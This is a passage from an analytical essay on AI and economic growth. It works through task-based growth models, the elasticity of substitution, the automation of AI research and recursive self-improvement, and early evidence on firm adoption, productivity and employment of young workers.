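Set every yᵢ to 1 at the start, so that output is also 1. Now AI does a share s of the tasks in unlimited amounts, for free. Because σ is below one, the inner exponent is negative, so each unlimited task adds zero to the average. The displaced workers move to the remaining tasks, each of which gets 1/(1 − s) times as much labor as before. Output becomes

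[(1 − s) × (1/(1 − s))^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1)) = (1 − s)^(1/(σ−1)).

The table shows how many times larger output would be.

| Share of tasks AI does for free | σ close to 0 | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.11 | 1.16 | 1.23 |
| 50% | 2 | 2.7 | 4 |
| 90% | 10 | 27 | 100 |

In the model's worst case, σ is close to zero, so people want all tasks in fixed proportions, as in Ramani and Wang's economy of opinion pieces and buildings.

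Doubling output over twenty years would add about 3.5% a year to growth, since 2^(1/20) ≈ 1.035. A tenfold rise in that time would add 12.2% a year. After those twenty years, growth would fall back to the rate at which the remaining tasks improve. Even the doubling would look like level 3 while it lasted, because it would push growth above 3% a year. Nobody could tell from twenty years of such growth figures alone whether the acceleration was permanent.

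Level 1 requires much less automation. An extra 1 to 1.5 percentage points of growth a year for a decade or two raises output by 10% to 35%. In this model, AI would have to take over between 5% and 26% of all work to produce that gain, depending on σ and the size of the gain. At level 2, AI does half of cognitive work. If cognitive work is half of all work, then s = 25%, and output rises by a third when σ is close to zero and by 78% when σ is 0.5. None of these gains requires AI that can do the remaining tasks.

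However, the model makes three convenient assumptions. It assumes that everyone is equally good at every task, so a displaced translator can immediately nurse as well as anyone else. It includes only labor, so the new nurse needs no extra hospital beds. It also treats automation as free, whereas Lashkari, Li and colleagues (2026) stress in *AI and Scale* that firms have to pay fixed costs, such as training or fine-tuning a model, for each task they automate. Automating a task is then worthwhile only if there is enough of the same work to cover the fixed cost, and there may never be enough for Patel's biologist, whose laboratory prepares its slides in its own way.

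The gain can be much smaller when automation is neither free nor widespread, as in Acemoglu's 2024 forecast. According to Jones and Tonetti, he estimated that AI would add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth over the next decade. If AI did 5% of tasks for free, output in the model above would rise by at least 5%. Acemoglu expects firms to automate about that share of tasks but GDP to rise by only 1 to 1.5%. This makes sense if AI saves perhaps only a quarter of the cost of each task.

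Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel replied in the same year that some of his empirical choices were too pessimistic, and estimated 0.7 points a year. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) argues that estimates are low partly because the evidence on savings comes mostly from tasks that are easy for AI, while complex tasks that depend on context will be harder to automate. Both 2024 forecasts fall short of level 1. They were made before AI could complete a project like the Bun translation, so they reflect the debate at the time more than what AI can add now.

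### Jones's "infinite software"

To show how little automation might achieve, Charles Jones asked in a May 2026 talk what would happen if we had infinite software (Jones 2026, *A.I. and Our Economic Future*). He answered that we would be just 2% richer, because software accounts for about 2% of American GDP.

The result depends on who moves. In this calculation AI makes the software tasks free, but nobody leaves them to do something else, so the remaining tasks get no extra labor. Output then rises only because software no longer limits it, and the formula becomes

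(1 − s)^(σ/(σ−1)),

where s is the share of GDP spent on the automated tasks. With s = 2% and σ = 0.5, this is 1/0.98 ≈ 1.02. With σ = 0.3, the gain is below 1%. If the people and machines that now produce software moved to other work and did it equally well, the gain at σ = 0.5 would be about 4%.

The difference becomes important when AI automates more than software. Jones and Tonetti also consider free automation of all cognitive labor, which they take to be half of labor income, or about a third of GDP. With σ = 0.3 and nobody moving, their formula gives a gain of about 19% (the paper rounds it to 18%). The other two rows below extend their example by letting people move.

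| What happens after all cognitive labor becomes free | Gain in output |
|---|---|
| Former cognitive workers produce nothing | 19% |
| They join the physical workforce, doubling it, but the machines stay the same | 48% |
| Physical labor and machines both grow by half | 78% |

So the 19% describes an economy in which AI does every office job and the former office workers stay idle. That might be realistic for the first few years, but it is too pessimistic an estimate of what such automation could eventually bring. Jones and Tonetti call these calculations warm-up exercises.

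Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), a post by the managing editor of the journal that published Jones's essay, nevertheless uses the 19% to summarize the case for modest growth. The post also lists limits unrelated to AI's abilities, including that AI will not create more land or natural resources and that organizations and political systems will take time to adapt.

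### Physical work

In *The key detail everyone’s getting wrong about AI and the economy*, the neuroscientist Körding and the labor economist Marinescu focus mainly on whether former office workers could add much to physical output. They divide the economy into work that people can do remotely, purely by processing information, and work that needs a body or equipment in a particular place. They argue that intelligence "saturates". An infinitely intelligent baseball player would still miss some balls, because his arms reach only so far and move only so fast.

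Their examples suggest how this could happen in an economy. Better software can optimize a production line, but the factory still needs assembly equipment, and manufacturing projects worth more than $100 million take an average of 25.6 months to build. AI may suggest new drugs, but researchers still have to test them on patients. If physical capacity grows slowly, adding more intelligence brings less and less growth.

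In Körding and Marinescu's model, workers who lose cognitive jobs move into physical ones, where two effects push wages in opposite directions. AI makes physical work more valuable, as when it handles a restaurant's marketing and purchasing so that the staff can serve more guests. But as more people share the same kitchens and tools, each of them adds less. Wages in the model often rise at first and fall later. Körding and Marinescu don't present this as a forecast, because the result depends on how readily people accept remote services in place of physical ones, which they say researchers could and should measure.

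The argument is a good reason to prefer the middle row of the table to the last one, at least until firms have built more equipment. It implies that AI could go well beyond level 2, doing all cognitive work, without growth accelerating for long. By this account, a shortage of equipment and bodies holds growth back, and a better world model would not directly relieve it. A reader replied that sufficiently capable AI could design robots and the factories to build them, so physical capacity need not grow slowly. That would take very good engineering software or robots that can handle unfamiliar surroundings, and probably both.

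### Growth since 1950

Machines have been taking over tasks for centuries without any of the abilities critics say AI lacks, so we can compare these models with history. Jones and Tonetti tried to measure how much of past growth this automation explains. In their model, a firm switches a task from people to machines when the machine becomes cheaper. The firm gains almost nothing at that moment, since the two cost the same, but it gains afterwards because machines keep improving faster than people. If a machine improves 3.6% a year faster, it will have a twofold advantage after about twenty years.

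For American private business from 1950 to 2023, they started with the growth of labor's effective productivity, a measure based on output per worker and labor's share of income. It averaged 2.3% a year. They estimated that machines took over about 1.7% of the remaining human tasks each year, which concentrated people on fewer tasks and so put more labor into each. At σ = 0.3, subtracting this effect leaves

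2.3% − 1.7% / (1 − 0.3) ≈ −0.1%.

On this estimate, people barely improved at the same tasks, and other improvements added little. Nearly all the growth must therefore have come from machines, which improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people did.

Jones and Tonetti next asked what would have happened if firms had stopped handing new tasks to machines in 1950, while machines kept improving at the tasks they already did and everything else improved as it actually did. The economy would have lost at least 87% of its growth in total factor productivity, which is output for a given amount of labor and capital. Better machines would have made their existing tasks cheaper, but those tasks would have mattered less and less while the tasks still done by people limited output.

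The size of the loss depends heavily on σ. It is at least 57% if σ is 0.1, and 134% if σ is 0.5, in which case productivity would have fallen. The thought experiment also assumes that inventors would have kept improving the old machines at the same pace, though they would presumably have changed what they worked on.

The estimate of how many tasks machines had taken over is the weakest part of the study. Jones and Tonetti call it a "heroic measurement". They asked OpenAI's Deep Research, an AI research tool, to list the essential tasks in each industry and judge what share of each task machines did in different decades, then averaged the answers. The resulting share for private business rises from about a third in 1950 to 81% in 2023. In the paper's appendix, the instructions for the car industry still refer to the fraction of farms that had automated a task.

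That slip may be harmless, but the result depends heavily on the AI tool's estimate of the pace of automation. If the true pace was half of what the tool reported, the machines' minimum lead over people falls from 3.6 points a year to 0.1, and the paper gives no figure for the lost growth in that case. The results have also changed between versions. In February 2026, according to Balsinde's (2026) summary of a talk by the two economists, *Past Automation and Future AI* found that automation accounted for around half of past growth and that machines improved 5% a year faster than people.

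The broad pattern doesn't depend on these details. American income per person has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years, enough to roughly quadruple it every 70 years. Machines that understood nothing helped produce that growth by taking over one task after another. But the growth rate never rose permanently, as it would have to for level 3.

### Two simulations of the future

To look ahead, Jones and Tonetti added a feedback loop to their model. Automation raises output, some of the output pays for research, and research improves machines, which then take over more tasks. In one simulation, machines throughout the economy keep improving as they have in private business since 1950. In the other, all machines improve as fast as they have in the computer industry. The table shows the results from the March 2026 version.

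| | Machines improve as in private business | Machines improve as in the computer industry |
|---|---|---|
| Machines' lead over people | 3.6 points a year | 9.5 points a year |
| Economic growth | 2.5% by 2075 | Over 6% by 2030, almost 10% by 2040 |
| Income per person | 13% above the old trend in 2060 | Infinite before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people |

Income becomes infinite in the equations, but in reality some shortage would stop growth long before that point. The paper is still preliminary, and its numbers are changing. Growth in the faster simulation reaches almost 10% in the paper but 13% on Jones's slides from May.

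Each simulation has three versions. In one, machines eventually do everything. In another, people always keep a fixed 3% of the tasks. In the third, people always do something, but their share of the tasks shrinks toward zero. If machines improve at the slower pace, the three versions are indistinguishable for the next 75 years. So at that pace, growth this century would be almost the same whether or not AI could ever learn the last 3% of tasks.

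The versions do differ in the long run. If 3% of tasks always need people, growth eventually slows to the rate at which people improve, which Jones and Tonetti assume to be 0.5% a year, well below today's growth. If the human share shrinks toward zero without ever reaching it, growth can still accelerate. At the slower pace of improvement, it heads toward 19% a year, though extremely slowly. A lasting acceleration therefore requires the human share to keep shrinking, but it doesn't require full automation at any date.

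### Which assumptions the optimists reject

The simulations are unlikely to convince people who expect AI to transform the economy within a few years. In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) points out that a growth economist would have recognized the model's building blocks ten years ago. He commented on an earlier version, but the assumptions he questions are still in the March version.

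One of them concerns which tasks research improves. In the model, a single stock of ideas improves machines at all tasks in a fixed pattern, so nobody can aim research at the tasks that hold everything else back. Coey expects firms to target those tasks, because they take up a growing share of spending and anyone who automates one will earn a fortune. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) describes a similar effect in a model where machines need data to improve. If σ is at most one, firms direct more capital to the tasks with the least data, and automation keeps rising.

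Coey's objection changes the pattern of automation but keeps σ the same. It is convincing about incentives, but large rewards don't guarantee quick success. Car companies had strong reasons to automate driving, but Jones notes that it has taken more than twenty years since the driverless race held in 2005 by DARPA, the American military's research agency.

Coey would also add digital workers to the model as a third way of doing a task, beside people and ordinary machines. In the simulations the number of people grows by 1% a year, whereas firms could add digital workers as fast as they could pay for them. Labor would then no longer be scarce in tasks that digital workers could do, but adding more of them would not help with the rest. Coey's example is software engineering, where AI is already close to being a digital worker. Whether the same will be true of nursing or plumbing is the point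 in dispute.

A third suggestion is that AI could make people better at the tasks they still do. The model rules this out because either a person or a machine does each task, but Coey thinks people and AI will often do the remaining human tasks together. Suppose σ is close to zero and AI does half of all tasks for free, which doubles output. If AI also makes people 50% more productive at the other half, which is the weak link, output triples even though AI still can't do those tasks alone.

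The blogger McCluskey, who heard Jones speak, wrote as Bayesian Investor in July 2026 that he expects growth of at least 30% a year by 2040. He thinks machines will take over the remaining tasks much faster than Jones's data suggest, because AI became capable of general-purpose learning about ten years ago and the data end between 2017 and 2023. He predicts that by about 2030, AI will outperform people at every task that growth requires, including physical ones. He doesn't dispute the value of σ.

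McCluskey's case rests on robots. He believes that their software can already learn about as well as people and mainly needs more computing power and data, and that the rest is ordinary hardware engineering. Part of his evidence is the rapid growth of METR's time horizons, which he extends to physical work. This is a big extrapolation, because METR mostly measures software tasks. Patel agrees that hardware isn't the fundamental obstacle, but he thinks robots still lack a humanlike ability to learn.

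McCluskey adds that σ stops mattering once human labor no longer limits growth, and expects energy to become the limit instead. But if energy is scarce and nothing can replace it, a low σ will hold output back just as it did when labor was scarce. The difference is that a country can build power stations much faster than it can raise and train more people, so the limit on output could rise faster.

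His forecast therefore doesn't count against the necessity premise at level 3. He expects explosive growth because he thinks AI will soon have general abilities, not because he thinks such growth is possible without them.

### Does every task hold growth back?

Jones and Tonetti's model uses a single σ below one for all tasks, which makes every task essential, including playing professional sports. *We Won't Be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) instead distinguishes between bottleneck and accessory work. Work is a bottleneck if output can grow without limit only when the amount or price of that work does too, and accessory if output can grow without limit while both stay bounded.

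Restrepo's possible bottlenecks include producing food, housing and energy, maintaining infrastructure, delivering goods, advancing science and keeping order. Accessory work might include crafts, literature, fine dining and customer support. If the number of string quartets never grew, the economy could still build more and more power stations, and musicians would not end up earning most of the world's income. Restrepo stresses that these are only examples, since what becomes a bottleneck will depend on future tastes and technology.

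He then assumes that computers can do any work with a finite amount of computing power, and that computing power grows without limit. Under these assumptions, the economy eventually automates every bottleneck, but people may still do some accessory work because computing power is worth more elsewhere. Output then grows as fast as computing power. People still earn wages, but no more than it would cost to have computers do their work, and labor's share of total income falls toward zero.

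If Restrepo's distinction is right, even unlimited growth doesn't require AI to do everything. An inability that affects only accessory work wouldn't stop AI from reaching level 3. However, his paper can't show that AI could reach level 3 despite the named deficits, because he assumes that it can do any bottleneck task with enough computing power. He supposes that computers will do physical work by controlling machines, and that a lot of computing power can make up for the lack of a therapist's "human touch".

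Many people would rather see a human therapist even if a machine were better. That preference could keep machines from replacing human therapists, but it would limit growth only if therapy were a bottleneck. Similarly, fans who want to watch people compete would not accept a robot league, but the economy can grow without more sports.

### One-time gains and lasting acceleration

The formula for free automation implies that AI can make an economy several times richer while people still do a large part of the work. Growth that stays high forever is much harder to get, because every halving of the human share multiplies output by the same factor. At σ = 0.3, cutting the share from 100% to 50% multiplies output by 2.7, and so does cutting it from 4% to 2%. To keep growth constant, firms have to keep halving the human share at a constant pace. To make growth accelerate, they have to halve it faster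 each time, or people and machines have to improve faster at what they already do.

Output that grows by 30% a year for ten years becomes about 14 times as large. In the simple model, the human share of today's tasks would have to fall to 7% in that decade if σ is close to zero, or to 27% if σ is 0.5. Growth could therefore meet Besiroglu's ten-year condition for explosive growth while people still did between 7% and 27% of the tasks. For a second decade of such growth, the share would have to fall to between 0.5% and 7%. If people always had to do the last 3% of tasks, free automation could multiply output by at most about 33 when σ is close to zero and about 1,100 when σ is 0.5. Land, energy and equipment, which this model ignores, would presumably slow growth earlier.

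Jones similarly writes in the abstract of his essay that growth can accelerate only if firms automate "the vast majority of the weak links". In other growth models, the pace of automation matters. According to *Bridging Distant Ideas*, Davidson and colleagues find that output can explode despite bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) finds that progress in AI research slows if the share of tasks that only people can do shrinks too slowly.

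These models separate tasks that machines can do from tasks they can't, without specifying why. None of them includes causal reasoning, grounding or any other named ability. A task may therefore be a weak link because AI lacks one of these abilities, or for some other reason. Jones and Tonetti give five examples of work that people may keep for decades: sitting up with a confused dementia patient, rewiring a building during a renovation, looking after a kindergarten class, settling a difficult business deal and competing in professional sports.

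Of these tasks, rewiring most clearly requires the abilities critics say AI lacks. An electrician who opens a wall and finds cables from three different decades needs a picture of how the system works (a world model) and has to connect it with what she sees and touches (grounding). The patient with dementia may need somebody who understands what is frightening him, but who is also strong enough to lift him and familiar enough to calm him. In a business deal, the other side may want a person who can commit the company and take the blame, and sports stay human for reasons unrelated to any ability AI lacks.

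Some weak links involve neither human labor nor AI's abilities. A drug trial that follows patients for five years would take that long even if AI had every ability on the critics' list. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists computing power and data, along with human labor, as possible bottlenecks in AI research. The critics could therefore be wrong about which abilities matter and still be right that growth will not accelerate soon.

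A named deficit blocks level 3 only if the work that needs the ability is a bottleneck, nobody has found another way to get the same result, and people can't do the work fast enough even with AI's help. Rewiring old buildings might not meet these conditions. If robots could build houses from standard parts, with the cables already in the walls, a rich economy might replace many of its old buildings and keep growing for a long time with the electricians it has.

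## Could such systems automate research and remove the remaining limits?

As long as only people can rewire old buildings, the number of electricians limits how many buildings get rewired. But AI that can't rewire anything might help engineers develop a robot that can. The necessity premise may therefore fail indirectly, because systems that are strong only in some fields could speed up research, which could produce tools for the tasks those systems can't do. Such research matters most at level 3, where growth keeps accelerating only if the human share of tasks keeps shrinking, but it could also help AI reach level 2.

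AI that lacks the ability might help create new tools that have it. Transformative impact could then still require the ability, but that would be a poor reason to expect little change. This route depends on whether AI needs the ability to begin the research.

### Developing new services as a service

Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, calls this route "comprehensive AI services". He imagines many systems that each provide a service, such as translation, instead of one system that can do everything. One of the services is developing new services. Drexler divides that work into tasks, including interpreting a client's request, suggesting designs, building and testing a system, and upgrading it after users respond. AI can take over these tasks one at a time, and no system has to rewrite itself.

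Drexler also distinguishes learning from competence. An employee gets better by doing her own job, but a developer can pool the experience of thousands of copies of a system and send them all an upgrade. His example is self-driving cars, whose developers can learn from millions of miles of driving a day without any individual car having to learn.

If this worked for office and laboratory tasks, it could make custom training cheap enough to undermine Patel's claim that automation needs continual learning. But a service that could learn any new task from a few of a biologist's comments would be close to the humanlike learner that Patel says is missing. A service that needed many examples but was cheap to run would be a clearer counterexample to his claim.

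Drexler's argument that AI can eventually automate all of AI research is weaker than his account of how automation could begin. He assumes that advances in AI will make it possible to automate every human task, and concludes that this includes research. A critic who thinks some ability will stay out of reach would reject the assumption. Drexler expected fundamental innovations to depend on human insight "for some time to come", but argued that automating the routine work of testing and combining ideas could still speed up research a great deal.

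He wrote just before large language models took off, and he described combinations of specialized systems. Developers have since found it cheaper to train one general model, called a foundation model, and adapt it to many uses. Suppose, with invented figures, that a separate system for each task costs $10 million, while a foundation model costs $5 billion plus $100,000 for each task. For 100 tasks, separate systems are cheaper, at $1 billion. For 10,000 tasks, they would cost $100 billion and the foundation model $6 billion. Automation could then spread suddenly, because thousands of small tasks become worth automating once somebody has paid for the foundation model.

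This counts against the view that separate narrow systems would slowly cover the economy. It also partly supports the critics, since breadth turned out to be a practical way to automate narrow tasks. But a broad model can still lack particular abilities. GPT-5 scored zero for storing long-term memories, yet it could work on tasks from dozens of occupations. Drexler's distinction between developing a service and providing it also still applies, because firms adapt general models to particular jobs with instructions, tools and extra training.

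### Which parts of research need the missing abilities?

Scientists use causal reasoning whenever they design an experiment, so research as people do it needs that ability. AI that lacks it can still contribute if people supply the causal reasoning where necessary. For example, AlphaFold 2 reveals little about how proteins fold, but a study by Hill and Stein, cited in *Bridging Distant Ideas*, found that it shifted basic research toward proteins whose structures had been unknown.

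Other findings the paper cites show how much research still depends on experts. AI speeds up drug discovery most for moderately novel drugs, and at firms that know the field well enough to filter out false positives. Natural scientists who use AI publish about three times as many papers as those who don't, but the range of topics has narrowed by 4.6%. The difference in output may partly reflect which scientists chose to use AI. The narrowing is a bigger concern for this route, because the research has to reach the tasks where AI is weak.

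Trial and error can also replace some causal reasoning, as it did in the projects where agents sped up the training of a small language model. But it requires a quick and reliable measure of success, and the agents that wrote the rejected papers for Kirgis and colleagues didn't have one.

Progress limited to measurable problems may not last. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, the economist Tom Cunningham and eight coauthors describe "growth spurts" that end when AI has improved only part of a process. If training a model involves two equally costly steps and AI makes one of them 100 times cheaper, the total cost falls by only about half, much as in Ramani and Wang's economy of opinion pieces and buildings. Some improvements also have a ceiling. A program that uses 50% of a chip's capacity can at most double its speed on that chip.

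### What OpenAI and Anthropic have measured

OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had built an automated "research intern". OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company based its claim on its own measurements.

By mid-August, OpenAI's agents were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every day that a person worked in its research organization. The median researcher, ranked by use of agents, was using more than $600 worth of AI a day at customer prices. These figures don't measure how much the agents achieved. Researchers were also running more experiments each than at any time since OpenAI began counting in January 2025, but they had more computing power too.

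OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether agents succeeded at the tasks researchers gave them. Success rates generally rose between January and July. But people had to intervene at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. The figures leave out tasks with uncertain outcomes, so they could overstate the agents' success rate if those tasks failed more often than the others.

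People at OpenAI still set the research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up or deploy a system. High-level planning accounts for very little of what the agents write. This could be because agents plan badly or because researchers prefer to do the planning themselves, and the published figures don't show which. OpenAI expects that the tasks hardest to automate will take up more of researchers' time and become the main bottlenecks.

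In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. Claude still does this work under human supervision. Karthik Tadepalli, a researcher at GovAI, explains in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* that Anthropic divided the work into 378 categories, weighted them by staff time and rated how far each was automated.

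Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. It published only the totals, so outsiders can't check whether the remaining work requires causal reasoning, continual learning or something else. The index is therefore evidence that AI with known gaps can do a substantial part of research, but it doesn't show what those gaps prevent.

Neither company claims to have automated the whole process. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* uses the term "recursive self-improvement" only for an AI system that can design and develop its own successor fully autonomously, and says, "We are not there yet."

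### Is the feedback strong enough?

AI can make researchers much faster without speeding up progress as much, because researchers also have to wait for experiments and computing power. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2024 OpenAI used only 10% of its research computing power for the final training of models, and the rest for experiments and other training that did not directly produce a public model.

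Anthropic's staff reported that Claude Mythos Preview made them roughly four times as productive. Anthropic estimated that the effect on productivity would have to be about ten times larger to double overall progress. Redwood Research disputes this in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* and guesses that progress would double if staff worked about five times as fast. Neither estimate comes from an experiment.

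Cunningham and colleagues ask whether the effect could sustain itself, so that AI progress would keep accelerating even if the number of researchers and the amount of computing power stayed fixed. In the simplified version they use for their calculation, this happens if

return on research × effect of AI's capabilities on research × effect of better algorithms on capabilities > 1.

They estimate the return on research at about 1, because research inputs and the efficiency of algorithms have both roughly tripled each year. They put the effect of better algorithms on capabilities at 6.5. The effect of capabilities on research must therefore be at least 1/6.5, or about 15%. In other words, each additional point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many AI benchmarks, would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the actual gain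 since coding agents appeared has been about 9%. The whole product is then

1 × 0.09 × 6.5 ≈ 0.6,

which is too low for a self-sustaining acceleration.

The 9% figure relies on engineers' reports of their own productivity, and it seems to be rising. The return on research is also uncertain because AI companies don't publish how they divide their research spending. In a July note for METR (2026), two of the coauthors call the calibration "very loose" and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

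METR later examined Anthropic using internal data and interviews with staff. According to Globaia, METR found that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not have surprised METR. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the speedup, mainly by assisting researchers. AI could not yet, on its own, make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training.

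These findings fit Redwood's guess better than Anthropic's, although progress on well-specified tasks isn't the same as overall progress. If METR is right, AI has sped up AI research considerably while people still supplied much of the judgment. But a process can run twice as fast without continuing to accelerate, so METR's finding doesn't contradict Cunningham and colleagues' calculation.

### Why the human share has to keep shrinking

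Tadepalli studies what happens when AI can do some research tasks but not others. In his model, AI progress raises both capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency, how much work AI can do on those tasks with a given amount of computing power.

Research tasks in the model are weak links, so even with unlimited computing power, AI can multiply research output by at most (1 − s)^(1/(σ−1)). The same formula limits the gain from free automation in the whole economy, but here s is the share of research tasks that AI can do. With Tadepalli's value of σ = 0.61, a research staff can produce at most about 6 times as much as it could alone when AI can do half of the tasks, and about 370 times as much when it can do 90%.

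Those multiples are large, but each new idea also tends to take more research than the last. Suppose every round of progress needs twice as much research as the one before. The limit then has to double each time as well, so the human share must fall by a factor of

2^(1−0.61) ≈ 1.31.

Starting at 50%, the share would have to fall to 38%, then 29%, then 22%. If it falls more slowly, people eventually limit the speed of the whole process, however cheap AI becomes. As in Jones and Tonetti's model, the share never has to reach zero.

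Greater capability isn't enough either. If the amount of computing power is fixed and AI doesn't become more efficient, a laboratory that automates more tasks has less computing power for each one.

Tadepalli calculates a return for each effect, and both returns must be above 1 for a self-sustaining acceleration. His main estimates are 3.45 for capability and 1.07 for efficiency. When he drew the inputs at random from plausible ranges, both returns were above 1 in 49% of cases. He stresses that this is not the probability of an acceleration, because the data are too poor. Efficiency had the lower return in 80% of cases, so the cost of running AI looks like a tighter limit than the tasks it can't do.

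That result seems to count against the necessity premise, but the estimate of AI's capability assumes much of what critics dispute. Tadepalli infers the share of tasks that AI can do from METR's time horizons. He assumes that a model can do every task up to a certain length and none longer, and that each doubling of this length automates about 60% of the remaining work. But real models fail at some short tasks. If AI can't do a task because it lacks a necessary ability, longer time horizons might never change that.

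If 3% of research tasks always needed a person, research in Tadepalli's model could never exceed about 8,000 times what people could do alone. With σ = 0.3, Jones and Tonetti's figure for the economy, the limit would be about 150 times. The missing ability would rule out endless acceleration but still allow an enormous increase in research. A shortage of computing power for experiments, which Tadepalli leaves out, might stop the increase much sooner.

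Explosive growth looks far easier to reach in models that ignore such limits. World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* puts the threshold at only 13% of tasks automated, but this assumes that slow human tasks can't hold back the others. The article accepts that they can, unless automation advances fast enough.

### From mathematics and code to other work

AI research could accelerate without much effect on the rest of the economy. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help improve algorithms, from broad ones, which raise economic output. The feedback loop requires only narrow capabilities. AI might keep getting better at optimizing training programs while improving slowly at sales or nursing, perhaps because there is too little data on those jobs.

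Economic reasoning supports this doubt. The world needs only so much mathematics, so making it nearly free would not make everybody rich, just as infinite software would add little in Jones's example. Skill in mathematics and coding may also carry over poorly to other jobs, such as plumbing.

Figures on revenue and programmers' pay add little to this case. AI companies' revenue has not leveled off, contrary to what some skeptics claim. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that it has grown about threefold a year. But outside investors, not customers, have paid for most of the companies' spending.

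Skeptics also expect programmers' total pay to rise if AI makes them more productive. There is little evidence on this. Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* reported in early 2026 that advertisements for software engineers on the job site Indeed were rising, but advertisements don't show what employers pay. Even flat pay wouldn't prove much about productivity. If AI doubled what each programmer could produce and customers wanted only 50% more software, employers would need a quarter fewer programmers, and total pay could fall.

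The best reply to the skeptics is that AI's skill in mathematics and coding only has to make it cheaper to build tools for other jobs, not carry over to those jobs directly. Patel thinks robots need data from a thousand different homes to learn to fold laundry. If AI found a training method that needed a tenth as much data, developers could collect it in a hundred homes, even if the AI had no information about laundry. That would make it cheaper to automate work task by task without giving any robot the ability to learn as people do.

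This reply works only where better algorithms can make up for missing data. Better algorithms can't shorten a five-year drug trial, and they may not help much with a sales job whose important facts nobody has recorded. The evidence from inside OpenAI and Anthropic doesn't show how common such cases are, because it comes from AI research. A better test would be whether methods developed with AI's help reduce the data and custom work needed to automate jobs in other fields.

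## What do jobs, output and adoption figures show so far?

AI companies are unusual employers, so their research departments are a poor guide to other workplaces, such as payroll offices or hospitals. Evidence on the wider economy comes from payroll records, national statistics and surveys of firms, and it mainly concerns level 1, a productivity gain on the scale of the internet.

### How many firms use AI

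The U.S. Census Bureau regularly asks a representative sample of firms whether they use AI. Between 17% and 20% said they did from mid-December 2025 to early May 2026, according to its *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). TechInformed, reporting on a U.S. Bureau of Economic Analysis paper, puts the share at just over 21% for the second quarter of 2026.

The earlier trend is hard to interpret because the Census Bureau changed its survey question. Until November 2025, it asked whether a firm used AI in "producing goods or services". It now asks about use in "any of its business functions" (Federal Reserve, 2026). A furniture maker that uses AI only to write advertisements could truthfully answer no to the old question and yes to the new one.

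Measured adoption depends heavily on how the survey question is worded. Mint's *Investors expect AI use to soar. That's not happening*, which used the old question and weighted firms by their number of employees, put adoption at 11% in November 2025, slightly lower than before. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, used the new question and found 32% for November to January. Adoption can hardly have tripled in a few weeks, so most of the difference must come from the new wording.

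Adoption figures also depend on who is surveyed. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) cites a survey of individuals rather than firms. Goldman Sachs surveyed 2,473 graduates of its training program for small businesses (The Tribune, *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc*, 2026). Another survey of small businesses appears in PYMNTS's *New Data Shows Small Businesses Use AI to Grow Without Hiring*.

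| Who answered | What they reported | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Firms in the Census Bureau's sample | Using AI in any business function | 18% |
| The same firms, weighted by employees | The same | 32% |
| Individuals, November 2025 | Using generative AI for work | 41% |
| Small businesses (PYMNTS) | Using AI at least occasionally | 74% |
| Graduates of Goldman's program, August 2026 | Using AI in the business | 86% |

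Businesses that use AI can be using it very little. In Goldman's survey, only 18% of the businesses that used AI said they had fully integrated it into their core operations.

Limited adoption could by itself keep the economy below level 1. Suppose that only firms using AI benefit from it, that they employ 32% of all workers and that their productivity is average. To raise the whole economy's productivity growth by 1 to 1.5 percentage points a year, they would have to raise their own by

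1 / 0.32 ≈ 3.1 to 1.5 / 0.32 ≈ 4.7 points a year.

### Revenue and productivity

In late 2025, AI revenue was estimated at about $50 billion a year, according to Mint. JPMorgan Chase estimated that technology companies would need about $650 billion a year to make their planned spending on AI infrastructure worthwhile. If revenue tripled in a year, in line with the growth rate that Cunningham and colleagues cite, it would reach about $150 billion by late 2026, less than a quarter of that target. But the target concerns investors' returns, and AI could fall short of it and still transform the economy if competition kept prices low.

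Economists disagree about whether AI has affected national productivity. *The AI Labor Debate* (Tawil, 2026) reports that Erik Brynjolfsson and Jason Furman think it has begun to. According to Chicago Booth Review's *Why AI Isn’t Boosting the Economy*, Anders Humlum, an economist who studies Danish data, has found only "paltry" effects on company earnings and growth.

The Danish research found modest productivity gains, and JPMorgan found no clear link between AI use and productivity growth across industries. The Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, however, found faster growth in some industries with high AI use and well-educated workers. *AI and the radiologist apocalypse that wasn't*, from the newsletter Faster, Please!, tries to reconcile these findings by suggesting that firms first pay to reorganize and benefit later, so early adopters are already ahead. This is plausible but hard to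 test, because it can explain both a gain and the lack of one. The industries that use AI most might have grown faster even without it.

### Fewer jobs for young workers

The most widely discussed evidence of an effect on jobs comes from the payroll company ADP. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) studied firms that were in ADP's records throughout January 2021 to June 2026. Together, these firms had between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees each month. They sorted occupations into five groups by how exposed their tasks are to language models.

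They found no widespread job loss. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment in the sample grew by about 6%, and in the most exposed group by about 4%. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups while growing by about 10% in the other three. Compared with growth of 10%, the shortfall is

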